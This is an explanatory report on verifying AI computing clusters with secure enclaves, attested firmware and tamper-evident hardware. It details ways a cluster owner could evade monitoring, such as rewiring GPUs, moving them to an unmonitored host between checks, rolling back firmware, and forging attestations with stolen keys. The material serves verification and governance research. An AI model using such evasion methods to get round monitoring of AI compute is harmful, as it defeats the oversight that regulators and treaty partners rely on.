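# Secure enclaves, attested firmware and tamper-evident hardware for monitoring AI computing clusters

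## What the verifier needs to know and the terms used

Researchers in AI governance propose combining three kinds of computer security, namely secure enclaves, attested firmware and tamper-evident hardware, so that an outside party can check what the owner of an AI computing cluster does with it. A cluster can contain many thousands of GPUs (graphics processing units), the chips that do most of the arithmetic in training and running AI models. The prover is the party that owns or operates the cluster and makes claims about its use. The verifier is the party that checks those claims, such as a regulator or a rival government that has signed the same treaty.

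Verification is needed wherever a rule depends on what a computation is for. For example, a United States executive order in force from October 2023 to January 2025 required developers to report training runs of more than 10^26 arithmetic operations (Rahman and Tajdari, *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, 2026). A regulator with such a rule needs a way to learn of unreported runs. Training looks much like other heavy computing from outside the building, so most proposals put a monitoring device or program close to the GPUs.

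### One server and its monitor

The NVIDIA DGX B300 is an example of a server that a verifier would monitor. It contains eight B300 GPUs and two Intel Xeon CPUs. The CPUs, with their memory, drives and operating system, form the host, the system that starts a set of GPUs, sends them data and controls them.

In this server, the host connects to the GPUs over PCIe, the standard link between a processor and its attached devices. In NVIDIA's *Components*, a parts guide for clusters of the same GPUs, the board that carries the eight chips has eight wide PCIe links. NVLink, NVIDIA's own, much faster link, connects the GPUs to one another at 1,800 gigabytes per second. Each GPU also has a network card, which carries up to 800 gigabits (100 gigabytes) per second to GPUs in other servers. These fast links among GPUs make up the backend network. Separate cards serve the slower frontend network, which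 carries requests, results and files.

Two details of the design matter to a verifier. The backend network cards connect directly to the GPUs, so data can pass between servers without going through either CPU. The motherboard and the GPUs sit in separate trays, each on sliding rails for easy access.

Rahman and Tajdari's monitoring program runs on the host and reads nine counters once a second: how busy the GPU and its memory are, how much memory is in use, power draw, temperature, two clock speeds, and PCIe traffic in each direction. Using only these counters, their classifier distinguished training from other work with 98.2% accuracy. A more intrusive monitor could also record the programs and data that the host sends over PCIe. Both kinds of monitor cover only the GPUs attached to that host.

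The owner could move the GPU tray to a motherboard in the next room, where no monitor runs. The first host would then correctly report that it has no GPUs, but the report would be the same whether the GPUs were in a repair shop, in a storeroom or in use for a forbidden training run. The owner could also leave the tray in place and move only the backend cables, connecting its eight GPUs to others that the verifier doesn't know about. The host's counters would still show busy GPUs.

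Both moves are forms of rewiring, which means connecting a GPU to a host or network other than the declared one. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes the same weakness in a scheme where approved chips sign records of their own work. The prover could mix in chips that keep no records, or "a malicious CPU could provide unlogged instructions to a compliant AI chip." Better software on the declared host does not help, because these instructions never pass through it.

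### What has to hold for the report to count

A trusted host is a host or other device whose reports the verifier relies on. An ordinary host does not qualify, because its owner has administrator rights and can edit the monitor to record busy GPUs as idle, or replay old figures. Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026), in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, note that someone with privileged access to the host can reset, forge or suppress a GPU's counters.

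The monitor therefore needs an enclave, also called a trusted execution environment, which is a part of a processor that runs code isolated from the machine's owner and operating system. In Intel's version, TDX, the processor encrypts the memory of a whole virtual machine. According to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026), neither the host operating system nor the hypervisor (the software that divides one physical machine into several virtual ones) ever has the keys. The hardware also detects any change to that memory. Before the code runs, the processor computes a cryptographic hash of it, called a measurement, which is a short fingerprint that changes if the code changes at all. The processor can then produce an attestation, a signed report of the device's identity and measurements that a remote party can check.

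Training a large model entirely inside a CPU enclave would often be impractical, but the enclave can check work done on a GPU. *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026), a paper on privacy guarantees in training, pairs a small, trusted CPU enclave with a fast, untrusted GPU. The enclave keeps the model's state and recomputes random samples of the GPU's work.

A monitor that hasn't been tampered with can still pass on false readings. It has no thermometer or power meter of its own, so it gets its figures through lower layers of software. These include firmware, the built-in code that starts a device and runs it at the lowest level. If the owner has replaced the GPU's firmware with a version that understates power draw, the enclave will sign the understated figure. Monfared and colleagues describe the GPU as "an opaque device" in a case where the host has an enclave and the GPU is untrusted.

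Attested firmware closes that gap, if it works as intended. Each device has a root of trust, which is the hardware and secret key, fixed at manufacture, that all later checks of the device depend on. Starting from this root, the device measures its firmware as it boots, and the verifier compares the result with a reference value, the measurement that approved firmware should produce. A related feature, secure boot, prevents unapproved firmware from running. NVIDIA's H100 GPU, which *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) discusses at length, has keys fused into the chip at the factory, secure boot, and attestation reports that a CPU enclave can check. Newer NVIDIA GPUs keep these features in confidential computing mode, a setting in which the GPU attests its state and encrypts its traffic with the host enclave. One good attestation is not enough, however, because the approved firmware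 has to stay in place continuously, as Baker and colleagues point out.

With both protections in place, the verifier knows what code was running on which chips, but not where the cables go. The owner can slide out a tray after an attestation is made, so a report that was accurate at the time may describe wiring that no longer exists. Confidential computing mode does not prevent this, because it protects a session between one host and its GPUs, and the owner can end the session, switch off the server and start the same GPUs elsewhere. The third requirement is therefore hardware that shows whether anyone has opened it.

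Tamper evidence also helps protect the other two safeguards. An owner who can open the case unnoticed may be able to extract the signing key and use it to forge every report described so far. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes enclaves as isolated even from the hardware's owner, but then lists published attacks that broke Intel's earlier SGX enclaves. Monfared and colleagues note that NVIDIA explicitly excludes advanced physical attacks from the scope of its confidential computing. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) judges that monitoring software based on enclaves is quick to deploy but probably not secure against sophisticated actors with unrestricted physical access, and that adding tamper evidence would make it more secure.

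### Tamper-evident, tamper-responding, tamper-proof

These terms are easy to confuse, and they imply different work for the verifier. Hardware is tamper-evident if opening or altering it leaves a sign that a later check can find. The reference-work entry *Tamper Evidence* requires an irreversible physical change. *Physical Security Attacks & Defenses* (Weingart, 1999) gives holographic seals and "bleeding" paint as examples. A seal doesn't prevent tampering or send an alert, so someone has to inspect it in person, or at least examine a trustworthy picture of it.

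Tamper-responding hardware detects when it is opened and immediately erases its keys or disables itself. Weingart's examples of detectors include membranes around the device and sensors for temperature, radiation and voltage. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes a sealed enclosure containing the AI chip and a second processor that checks on it. Tampering with the enclosure wipes the private key the chip uses to sign its claims, and can optionally blow microscopic fuses that permanently disable the chip. A verifier can detect this remotely because a device without its key can no longer produce a valid attestation. However, a false alarm may destroy an expensive GPU that nobody tampered with.

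FIPS 140-3, the American standard for cryptographic devices, reflects the same division. AMD's *Physical Security* explains that the standard's third security level calls for individually numbered seals, and the fourth calls for tamper detection and response around the entire enclosure.

A tamper-proof device would be one that no one can successfully tamper with. The *Tamper Evidence* entry says that engineers regard this as "merely an aspiration", and the word is best read that way in proposals. How much protection is enough depends on whether inspectors can visit. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), from the think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), suggests that tamper-evident chips could suffice where occasional physical inspections are possible, while stronger protection would make inspections less necessary.

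### Tenants and owners

Rahman and Tajdari distinguish two kinds of prover who might hide a training run. A cloud tenant rents GPU time and controls only the programs that run on it. The cloud company controls the operating system, the hypervisor and the hardware, so it can run the monitor where the tenant cannot tamper with it. The tenant cannot physically change the hardware, for example by moving a cable, but can still disguise training as something else or split one run among several cloud companies so that each part falls below a reporting threshold. If the verifier has good reason to trust the cloud company, ordinary access controls largely meet the three requirements.

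The other kind of prover owns or operates the hardware, controls all the software, and has plenty of time and good tools to open the server. Rahman and Tajdari say that, in this case, their classifier depends on hardware that prevents the owner from switching off the counters, altering their values or feeding invented ones to the monitor. They assume such hardware in their accuracy figures.

In the most extreme case, the owner is a state. In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Cankaya assumes a government that acts together with all its domestic companies and has the best hacking capabilities in the world. Such a prover can buy identical servers and rehearse an attack in private until it works reliably. It may also have influence over the firms that make the chips, or suspect that its rival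 does. Cankaya therefore does not rely on seals or signing keys alone, and assumes cameras, sensors or guards on site for the foreseeable future. The verifier may also want to steal the prover's models, so the prover has reason to refuse any monitor that can send out more than the agreed facts.

Even a state may prefer not to be caught cheating, and most of these proposals depend on that preference. *Security Against Covert Adversaries* (Aumann and Lindell, 2010) introduced the idea to cryptography. Earlier theory mostly dealt with parties who follow the rules but try to learn more than they should, or with parties who will do anything. A covert adversary is willing to cheat but does not want to be caught. The paper's protocols guarantee a "deterrence factor" ε, meaning that a strategy that would succeed in cheating with probability p is detected with probability at least ε × p.

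Cankaya turns this into a rule for hardware. Cheating is deterred when

chance of detection × cost of being caught > expected gain from cheating.

If the penalty for exposure is ten times what a hidden training run is worth to a prover, any chance of detection above 10% is enough in principle to deter it. The risk also accumulates with repetition, so an owner who rewires servers twenty times, with an independent 10% risk of detection each time, has only about a 12% chance of never being caught. A seal can therefore be useful even though it doesn't hold anything shut, and a verifier can inspect a random sample of machines instead of all of them.

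The rule is weaker in hardware than in cryptography because nobody can prove the chance that an inspector will spot a skilfully replaced seal, as Aumann and Lindell could prove a value for ε from the mathematics of a protocol. Ambiguity lowers the effective chance of detection further. Cankaya notes that a failed check may come from cheating, a software error or a cosmic ray that flipped a bit, and a prover who can plausibly blame a malfunction has less to fear. The inequality also offers no protection against a government that wants the forbidden model enough to accept being caught.

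### Shavit's proposal and the question of distance

Much of this thinking goes back to *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023), which set out a complete scheme for verifying compliance with rules on large training runs against a covert prover. Firmware on each AI chip would interrupt the chip at random moments, copy the part of the neural network then in its memory, and keep a hash of the copy. The prover would save a record of each training run, and the verifier could check the hashes against these records without seeing the secrets they contain. Governments would track chips from the factory onward, and inspectors would examine a random sample for missing records and signs of tampering. Shavit expected that an owner with unlimited physical access could defeat a chip's attestation, but that most such attacks would leave damage an inspector could find. The paper gave less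 attention to wiring. It suggested that a chip that cannot attest its own firmware might have to be "permanently mated to a host CPU" that can, but did not work out how to make the connection permanent. A footnote placed methods for confirming how a data center had connected its chips outside the paper's scope.

Later proposals differ in where they put the device that the verifier trusts. An enclave on the CPU, a few centimeters from the GPUs, has access to almost everything the host does, but it runs on a complex commercial chip in the owner's hands. A network tap, which copies or hashes the traffic on a cable, can sit between servers or at the edge of the cluster. A tap can be simpler, and the verifier can help design it, but Baker and colleagues warn that taps farther from the chips give a less detailed view. There are also more GPUs, and more cable that somebody could reroute, between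 a distant tap and the computation it is supposed to account for. How does verification change as the trusted device is placed farther from the GPUs?

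## Attested firmware: how a machine reports the code it booted

The verifier's trusted device is a computer, and the owner may have replaced the firmware it loads after power-on. Attestation therefore depends on the device's root of trust, which starts before everything else and keeps a record that later code cannot edit. Most chip makers keep the design of this part secret, but Caliptra and OpenTitan are open source.

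Caliptra is a block smaller than one square millimeter that a chip maker builds into a larger chip. According to CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra* home page, it is meant for data-center chips such as CPUs, GPUs, TPUs (Google's AI chips) and DPUs (network cards with their own processors). OpenTitan is a separate security chip. According to Google's *OpenTitan shipping in production* (2026), it already ships in Chromebook laptops, and Google expected to start using it in its data centers later in 2026.

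### From power-on to a signed report

A private key makes digital signatures, and anyone who has the matching public key can check them. At the factory, the maker writes a hash of its own public keys into the chip's fuses, which are bits that nobody can reset. The fuses also hold an encrypted random secret that is different for every chip.

The specification, CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra*, then sets out this order for a boot:

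1. Caliptra starts running its ROM, read-only code that nobody can change after manufacture.
2. The hardware decrypts the chip's secret, derives the device's identity key from it and erases the decrypted copy.
3. The ROM receives the first piece of changeable firmware. It checks the maker's public keys against the fuses, checks the signature on the firmware, and measures the code.
4. The ROM derives a new key pair that depends on this measurement and signs a certificate for it. A certificate is a signed statement about who holds a public key, and this one also contains the measurement.
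5. The first firmware measures Caliptra's main firmware, derives a key pair for it and signs its certificate in the same way.
6. The rest of the chip boots in stages. Each stage measures the next and deposits the result in Caliptra before running it.
7. When a request arrives, Caliptra signs a report of the measurements.

The maker signs a certificate for the identity key during manufacture, so a verifier who has the maker's public key can check the chain of signatures from the maker to the report. Altered firmware can't sign with the approved version's key, because a different measurement produces a different key.

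Caliptra can hold only eight measurements before its main firmware is running. If the surrounding chip loads more than eight pieces of code before then, attestation has to stay off until the next full restart, because the record would have gaps.

In OpenTitan's *Secure Boot*, the "silicon creator", who set up the chip at manufacture, signs the first changeable stage of the boot code, and the "silicon owner" signs everything after it. The ROM checks the creator's stage, which then checks the owner's first stage, and the device does not boot if a check fails. The owner cannot change the creator's stage. In an AI agreement, the prover would normally be the silicon owner, so the verifier would rely on the creator's stage to measure the prover's code accurately.

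### The extend formula

Caliptra keeps measurements in 32 registers of 384 bits each. Firmware can read a register but cannot write a chosen value into it. It can only extend it:

new register = H(old register || measurement)

Here H is a hash function and || means joining two values end to end. For a boot with three stages, whose measurements are m1, m2 and m3, the register starts at zero and takes these values:

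- R1 = H(0 || m1)
- R2 = H(R1 || m2)
- R3 = H(R2 || m3)

As a toy example, suppose that H multiplies the register's old value by 31, adds the measurement and keeps the last three digits, and that the approved stages have the measurements 412, 275 and 903.

| Boot | R1 | R2 | R3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved code (412, 275, 903) | 412 | 47 | 360 |
| Stage 2 altered (412, 276, 903) | 412 | 48 | 391 |
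| Stages 2 and 3 swapped (412, 903, 275) | 412 | 675 | 200 |

Changing one stage or the order of the stages changes the final value. With the toy hash, an attacker who altered stage 2 could easily get back to 360 by adding a third stage with the measurement 872. Caliptra uses the hash function SHA-384, for which the best publicly known way to find such a stage is to try about 2^384 candidates.

The verifier can't work out from a single number which code ran, so the server also supplies a log of the measurements. The log doesn't need protection because the verifier repeats the calculation from it and rejects the log if the result differs from the signed register value.

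Caliptra also records updates that take effect without a restart. Besides the current firmware's measurement, it keeps a second, cumulative register that it extends at every update. Suppose one machine went from version A to B to C, another went straight from A to C, and version B has a security hole. The machines' current measurements match because both now run C, but their cumulative registers differ. Version B could corrupt other stored data while it ran, but it could not undo its effect on the cumulative register.

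The cumulative record goes back only to the last full power-on. An owner could run forbidden firmware overnight, cut the power and boot the approved version with a clean register. A verifier can at least detect the restart if the machine's key does not survive it. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, built an enclave where outside evaluators tested a Google model without either side seeing the other's secrets. The enclave creates a temporary key pair at each boot and includes the public key in its attestation. If a monitor worked this way, a new key would reveal that the machine had restarted, but not what it had run since the last check.

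### Secure boot and measured boot

Secure boot refuses unapproved code, while measured boot records whatever code runs, approved or not. Ruiloba Portilla (2025) points out in *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability Standards in the Age of AI* that a chip needs only a public key that nobody can overwrite to support secure boot, but must hold a private key that nobody can read to support attestation.

Secure boot alone gives a remote verifier no evidence of which firmware a machine booted. It also accepts any firmware with a valid signature, which may include a version without the monitoring features an agreement requires. Measured boot records the firmware but doesn't block it, so a server with malicious firmware works normally, and the problem is detected only if somebody compares the server's measurements with the correct values. Caliptra combines both methods for its own firmware. In its basic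 mode, it only measures the rest of the chip's firmware, and the surrounding chip must block any firmware that shouldn't run.

Some GPUs have had neither protection. *FAARM* (Hasan, 2025) describes an attack called MOLE on Arm's Mali GPUs, which are common in phones. The operating system loads firmware into a small controller inside the GPU, and nothing checks the firmware's signature. An attacker who controls the operating system can substitute malicious firmware, copy protected data at more than 40 megabytes per second and change the results of AI models. Hasan proposes a signature and version check that takes 1.34 milliseconds on average, but tested it only in software emulation. NVIDIA's data-center GPUs do check their firmware at boot, as the next section explains.

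### Fresh reports and reference values

An owner could save a good report and resend it after changing the firmware. To prevent this, the verifier sends a nonce, an unpredictable random number, and the device includes it in what it signs. Caliptra lets a report-signing key work only while the measurements in its certificate match the current state, so a signature over a new nonce shows that those measurements are current.

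The verifier then compares each measurement with its reference value. *TrustMee* (Sadri Sinaki, Ahmad et al., 2026) uses the internet standard for attestation, which separates the "endorser", who vouches for the device, from the "reference value provider", who supplies the expected measurements. In ordinary data centers, the owner often fills one of these roles. Caliptra, for example, lets the owner, rather than the maker, sign a certificate for the device's key. If the owner is the prover, the verifier cannot rely on that certificate and needs one from the maker or a list of device keys that the verifier compiled independently.

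The verifier's software is also open to attack, because it has to read complicated files from the prover. Each type of chip needs its own code for this, and Sadri Sinaki and colleagues note that a bug in the code for one type can compromise the checking of all the others. Their design runs this code in a sandbox and measures it, so that the verifier can compare it with a reference value.

### Old versions and compromised keys

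Firmware with a known security flaw still has a valid signature from the maker. In a rollback attack, the owner reinstalls such a version to exploit the flaw. Caliptra firmware carries a security version number, and the chip stores a minimum version in fuses that can only count upward. The ROM will not boot firmware below the minimum, even if the signature is valid. The fuses may allow as few as 64 increases, so makers raise the minimum only for serious flaws.

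A chip maker can switch this protection off with another fuse, for instance when a separate device manages firmware versions. The setting appears in the certificate for the first firmware, so a verifier can reject machines that allow rollback. The certificate also shows whether the chip's debugging functions were unlocked. A verifier can set a stricter limit than the fuses do by removing old versions from its list of reference values.

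Chip makers need a way to withdraw signing keys. Caliptra's fuses hold the hash of a list of several keys, and the maker can revoke one and use the next. OpenTitan has four slots for each of two kinds of key. According to its documentation, the spare slots protect only chips made after the maker learns of a problem with a key.

Revoking a single device's identity is harder. Caliptra's identity certificate is permanent and has an expiry date in the year 9999. CHIPS Alliance recommends that makers run an online service where anyone can check whether a certificate is still valid. If a prover extracts the key from one GPU, the verifier has to discover the extraction and remove that GPU from its list of accepted devices.

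### SPDM and the parts of a GPU server

A GPU server contains several computers besides the host CPU, each with its own firmware. SPDM (Security Protocol and Data Model) is a common protocol that one component uses to attest to another. DMTF, an industry standards group, publishes SPDM, which became an international standard with ISO/IEC's *Security protocol and data model (SPDM) collection* (2026).

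DMTF's *SPDM Specification* defines how a requester, such as the host, queries a responder, such as a GPU. They first negotiate a protocol version, features and cryptographic algorithms. The requester then fetches the responder's certificates and sends a nonce, which the responder signs. Next, the requester requests measurements, which the responder can also sign. Finally, the two can establish keys for an encrypted connection.

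SPDM requires only the opening messages. Support for certificates, challenges and measurements is optional, so a product can comply with SPDM without being able to attest its firmware. Signing the measurements is also optional, but a verifier outside the building needs signed measurements because the host could alter unsigned ones before passing them on.

| Component | What altered firmware could do | Can it attest in late 2026? |
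|---|---|---|
| CPU | Break the enclave's isolation | Yes, with Intel TDX or AMD SEV-SNP |
| GPU | Report false activity figures | Yes, on recent NVIDIA data-center GPUs |
| Baseboard controller | Restart the server or change other settings | Depends on the model |
| Network card | Carry undeclared traffic between GPUs | Depends on the model |
| Switch | Copy or redirect traffic | Depends on the model |

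The baseboard controller is a small computer on the motherboard that lets administrators restart and update a server remotely, even when the main system is off. In some Caliptra systems it also delivers the firmware at boot. A malicious controller could then withhold an update, but could not get unsigned Caliptra firmware accepted.

The CPU and GPU entries are based on working systems. Trask and colleagues ran their evaluation in a Google Cloud enclave with an NVIDIA H100 GPU, and both parties checked the enclave's attestation before sending their data. For the other three components, a verifier would have to test each model and obtain reference values for it. The network cards matter most because, in a server like the DGX B300, an unattested card could send the GPUs' data to undeclared machines even while the CPUs and GPUs ran approved firmware.

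### What a good attestation leaves open

A valid attestation shows that a device with a certified key loaded code with a known hash, but the code may still be unsafe. Trask and colleagues give the example of an enclave that runs a remote-login program with no firewall. An administrator could log in after the measurement and change the software without changing the signed hash. Somebody therefore has to examine the code for bugs and back doors before its hash becomes a reference value.

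The maker's keys are another weak point, and the damage depends on which key a thief obtains. A thief with the key that signs firmware can make malicious code pass secure boot, but the ROM still measures that code, so a verifier who checks reference values will notice. A thief who has the key that signs device certificates can invent a device that exists only in software and have it attest to anything, so comparing measurements would not expose it.

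A rival state may also distrust the chip manufacturer. Trask and colleagues state that an enclave's guarantees hold only if the data-center operator and the chip manufacturer do not collude. That assumption is reasonable for two companies in a commercial test, but much less so if both answer to the government under inspection. Open projects such as Caliptra don't remove the concern. CHIPS Alliance (2025) lists AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, all American companies, as the founders who decide Caliptra's major technical questions.

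Open designs let outsiders look for flaws. NCC Group (2023), a security company, reviewed Caliptra, including its defenses against attackers who disturb a chip's operation to make it skip a check. Fraunhofer AISEC's *OpenTitan Silicon Evaluation* tested finished chips. But publishing a design does not prove that a factory followed it. The CHIPS Alliance specification does not cover the security of the manufacturing process, where the device secrets originate.

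A Caliptra block relies on the surrounding GPU for many of its measurements, so even an uncompromised block is of limited use if the GPU supplies false ones. The specification lists this threat but gives no countermeasure.

Reproducible builds help check whether a machine runs the published source code. If the same source always produces the same file, anyone can rebuild the firmware and calculate the reference hash. One honest rebuilder who gets a different hash is enough to expose a substitution. Trask and colleagues used this method for most of the software in their enclave.

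They could not use it for the CPU's lowest-level firmware, which Intel and AMD keep closed. They argue that this layer is the same for every customer, so an operator cannot use it to target one victim. The argument is weaker between states, because a back door in every chip would still help a government that knew about it.

Requiring several independent parties to sign firmware would reduce the power of any one maker. Caliptra firmware already carries signatures from both the maker and the owner, and a chip can store a hash of the owner's keys in its fuses so that it boots only firmware the owner has approved. If an agreement assigned this second key to the verifier, the maker could no longer introduce new Caliptra firmware alone, although it would still control the ROM, the circuits and the device certificates. Some researchers conclude that rivals should not rely on any chip that both sides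 would have to trust (discussed in a later section).

### The move to post-quantum signatures

Many attestation systems use ECDSA, a signature scheme that a large quantum computer could break. An attacker with such a computer could calculate a device's private key from its public certificate and forge its reports. The American standards body NIST has approved replacements, including ML-DSA, which relies on mathematical structures called lattices, and SLH-DSA, which uses only hash functions.

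Under the current Caliptra specification, the device signs each certificate it issues with both ECDSA and ML-DSA. CHIPS Alliance has also added protection against attacks that infer a key from a chip's power use or timing while it computes ML-DSA signatures.

OpenTitan supports post-quantum signatures for boot checks but not yet for attestation. The first chips can check firmware with SLH-DSA, and the newer documentation requires ML-DSA alongside ECDSA by default. OpenTitan's *Device Attestation* still specifies ECDSA for the keys that sign reports. Google plans to support ML-DSA for attestation in the second generation. Until then, an attacker with a quantum computer might be able to forge a report about the firmware even if they could not install false firmware.

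The common standards now also support signature schemes designed to resist quantum attacks. Milburn (2026), in *New TPM 2.0 specification aims to enhance security against quantum threats*, reports that ML-DSA is now an option for TPMs, the separate security chips found in many computers. DMTF's *SPDM 1.4 Features* (2025) lists ML-DSA and SLH-DSA as additions to SPDM, but two components cannot negotiate the use of an old and a new signature scheme together.

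Using both is a sensible precaution because new schemes can fail too. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* described an AI-discovered attack that significantly weakens HAWK, a signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers. The attack affected no production systems. A report with two signatures stays secure as long as one of the schemes does, provided the verifier requires both signatures to be valid.

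On December 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their researchers had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They named no algorithms, so only the small group with access to the findings can tell whether the weaknesses affect ECDSA or any other signature algorithm used in attestation. The companies said that NIST's post-quantum standards are unaffected, and both plan to finish moving their own systems to post-quantum cryptography in the first half of 2027.

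Owners of installed GPUs may not be able to move to post-quantum attestation. If a chip's ROM can create only an ECDSA identity, no firmware update can give it a post-quantum root of trust. A verifier would need to know which GPUs in a cluster have this limit and be ready to stop accepting their reports.

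## An enclave on the host CPU and the GPUs in the same server

Cloud companies already rent servers in which both the CPU and the GPUs support attestation. The host runs a confidential virtual machine, an enclave that holds a whole operating system, on a processor with Intel TDX or AMD SEV-SNP. The hypervisor assigns NVIDIA GPUs to this enclave, and they run in confidential computing mode. NVIDIA introduced this mode with its Hopper GPUs (the H100 and H200) and kept it in the newer Blackwell generation (such as the B200).

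Chip makers designed these features to keep a customer's data secret from the cloud company. A verifier would use them to protect its monitor from a prover who owns the server and also works inside the enclave, where the prover's training program and the monitor would both run. *ENCLAVEX* (Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues, 2026) describes how an administrator of Kubernetes, a common program for managing software on many servers, can open a command line in a confidential virtual machine and act as its most privileged user. The paper's system measures each application as it runs and releases decryption keys only to those that match a policy. A monitor would need a similar barrier between itself and the prover's engineers.

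### From power-on to a shared key

NVIDIA keeps much of the design secret. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2026), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, reconstructed it by intercepting the traffic between NVIDIA's drivers and an H100 and comparing the results with the company's patents. Nertney (2023), in *Confidential Compute on NVIDIA Hopper H100*, gives NVIDIA's own account. Together they yield this sequence:

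1. The hypervisor switches confidential computing mode on, either over PCIe or through the baseboard controller. The setting takes effect when the GPU next resets. During the reset, the GPU wipes its memory and closes most of its control registers to the host.
2. A small security processor in the GPU starts from read-only code, which checks NVIDIA's signature on the processor's firmware. On some boards a separate chip checks it too.
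3. The enclave boots. NVIDIA's driver, running inside it, sends the GPU the firmware for its main control processor. The security processor checks the signature before this firmware runs.
4. The driver and the control processor open an SPDM session and carry out a Diffie-Hellman exchange, a method by which two parties derive a common secret over a line that others can read.
5. Both sides derive 44 session keys from the secret. Commands, data going to the GPU and data coming back all have separate keys.
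6. Software in the enclave requests an attestation report from the GPU and checks it. The enclave then sets the GPU to "ready", and programs can run.

The GPU cannot read the enclave's private memory, so the two exchange data through a shared buffer that the host can also see. The sender encrypts the data before placing it there. Each side keeps its own count of messages and uses it when encrypting and decrypting, so a message that the host records and resends fails to decrypt.

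The key exchange in step 4 ties a particular GPU to a particular enclave, because only those two hold the session keys. The session lasts until the driver unloads, the virtual machine shuts down or the GPU resets, so it can continue for as long as the server runs or end a minute after the verifier's check. According to Nertney, a reset must wipe the GPU before it can open a new session.

### Two reports and how to join them

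Each H100 has a private identity key in its fuses. NVIDIA keeps the matching public key. Nertney writes that the company destroys all other copies of the private key during manufacture, but a verifier has to take this on trust. At every full reset, the GPU derives an attestation key from a fused secret and its firmware measurements, and uses the identity key to sign a certificate for it. The report signed with the attestation key contains 64 records, each with a hash of some firmware or setting, and the versions of the driver and firmware.

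The checking software follows the certificates back to NVIDIA's root certificate. It uses its own copy of the root, so a corrupted driver cannot supply a false one. It then checks with NVIDIA's servers whether the company has revoked any of the certificates, downloads the reference values and compares them with the report.

The GPU's report doesn't cover the driver, as the security company CENSUS points out in *Challenging the Boundaries of Confidential Computing for AI* (2025), an assessment of TDX with H100 GPUs on Google Cloud. The GPU measures the firmware that the driver loads, but a malicious driver could still interfere with the key exchange. A verifier can check the driver only through the CPU's report, and only if the virtual machine's measurements cover the disk where the driver is stored. *C8s* (2026), a design for running Kubernetes in enclaves, therefore treats the CPU as the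 "trust anchor" for the pair.

On an Intel processor, the enclave first obtains a local report that no outsider can check. A separate Intel enclave on the same host turns this into a signed "quote". *Proof of Cloud* (2025) explains that Intel issues a certificate binding the key behind the quote to that host platform, so a verifier can tell one CPU from another. The quote contains measurements of Intel's TDX software, the virtual machine's firmware and the code that booted after it, plus 64 bytes that the enclave's software can fill. AMD's equivalent also signs a measurement of the virtual machine at launch. A verifier needs such a report even when the hardware is sound, because the owner's hypervisor creates the virtual machine. *PAL*M* (2026), a system for attesting properties of AI models, therefore assumes that an enclave is untrusted until its quote passes verification.

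Two valid reports don't show that the two chips are working together. An owner could send the quote from an enclave in one server with the report of a GPU in another. The procedure built in CENSUS prevents this by using the 64 free bytes in the quote. The client first sends a nonce. A program in the enclave creates a new key pair and a certificate, and puts the nonce and a hash of the certificate into those bytes. The client checks the quote and then opens an encrypted connection, accepting only that certificate. It asks for the GPU's attestation over this connection, so the answer must come from the enclave it has just checked.

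Patidar, Bindra and colleagues (2026) join the CPU and GPU reports more directly in *Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware Using Intel® TDX and Encrypted CVMs*. Their company, Manifold Labs, rents out GPUs that belong to anonymous owners. The enclave collects the GPU attestation and embeds it in the free bytes of the CPU's quote, so one signature covers both.

Intel offers the check as a service. Its "composite" attestation covers up to eight H100 or B200 GPUs in one request (Intel, 2026). Intel checks the CPU's quote, forwards the GPU evidence to NVIDIA and returns one signed token with both results. The service did not yet work on Google Cloud when CENSUS ran its tests in April 2025, so CENSUS built its own procedure.

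In Intel's sample token, the entry for each GPU gives the model, a unique ID and the firmware version, and shows that secure boot is on and debugging is off. No field identifies the GPU's slot or motherboard, and Intel's description allows the GPU server to be "local or remote". To conclude that the GPU is connected to the enclave, a verifier must first confirm that the enclave runs approved software, which would not pass on a report from a GPU somewhere else.

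### Three claims about a GPU

| Claim | Evidence in the standard procedure |
|---|---|
| This GPU is genuine | Certificates leading to NVIDIA, and measurements that match the reference values |
| This GPU is in session with this enclave now | A fresh nonce, an approved driver, and a CPU report joined to the GPU's report |
| This GPU has served no other host since the last check | None |

A verifier needs to trust little more than NVIDIA's keys to establish that a GPU is genuine. Verifying the current session also requires trusting the CPU, because the driver that holds the session runs there, and checking that the owner has not split the GPU. NVIDIA's Multi-Instance GPU feature can divide one chip among several virtual machines, each with its own driver and keys, so a monitor in one virtual machine would cover only that machine's share of the GPU. CENSUS could not switch the feature on in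 its Google Cloud test, but NVIDIA intends it to work in confidential computing mode.

The claim about other hosts fails if the owner moves the GPUs to another host and back between checks. Suppose the verifier checks a server at noon and again at six. At five past noon, the owner shuts down the enclave, switches confidential computing mode off and connects the GPUs to another host for a forbidden training run. At half past five, the owner returns them, switches the mode back on and starts the approved enclave, so every check at six succeeds.

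Nothing in the GPU's report would reveal the owner's hidden run. The fields that Gu and colleagues list describe the GPU's present firmware and settings, not its past. The attestation key is also the same as before, because the GPU derives it from the same secret and the same firmware. The memory wipe that protects one customer's data from the next customer also removes the traces of the hidden run.

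Switching a GPU's confidential computing mode on or off takes no special skill. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* describes running eight B200s with the mode on and then with it off, on the same host and disks.

### Closing the gap between checks

One remedy is to lock the GPU in a mode where it refuses all work until it has checked the enclave's measurements against an approved list. Locking it in confidential computing mode would not be enough, since the owner could start a different enclave without the monitor. In the procedure that Gu and colleagues reconstructed, the GPU proves its identity to the enclave but receives no proof in return. NVIDIA would therefore have to add the check to the firmware and prevent owners from reinstalling a version without it.

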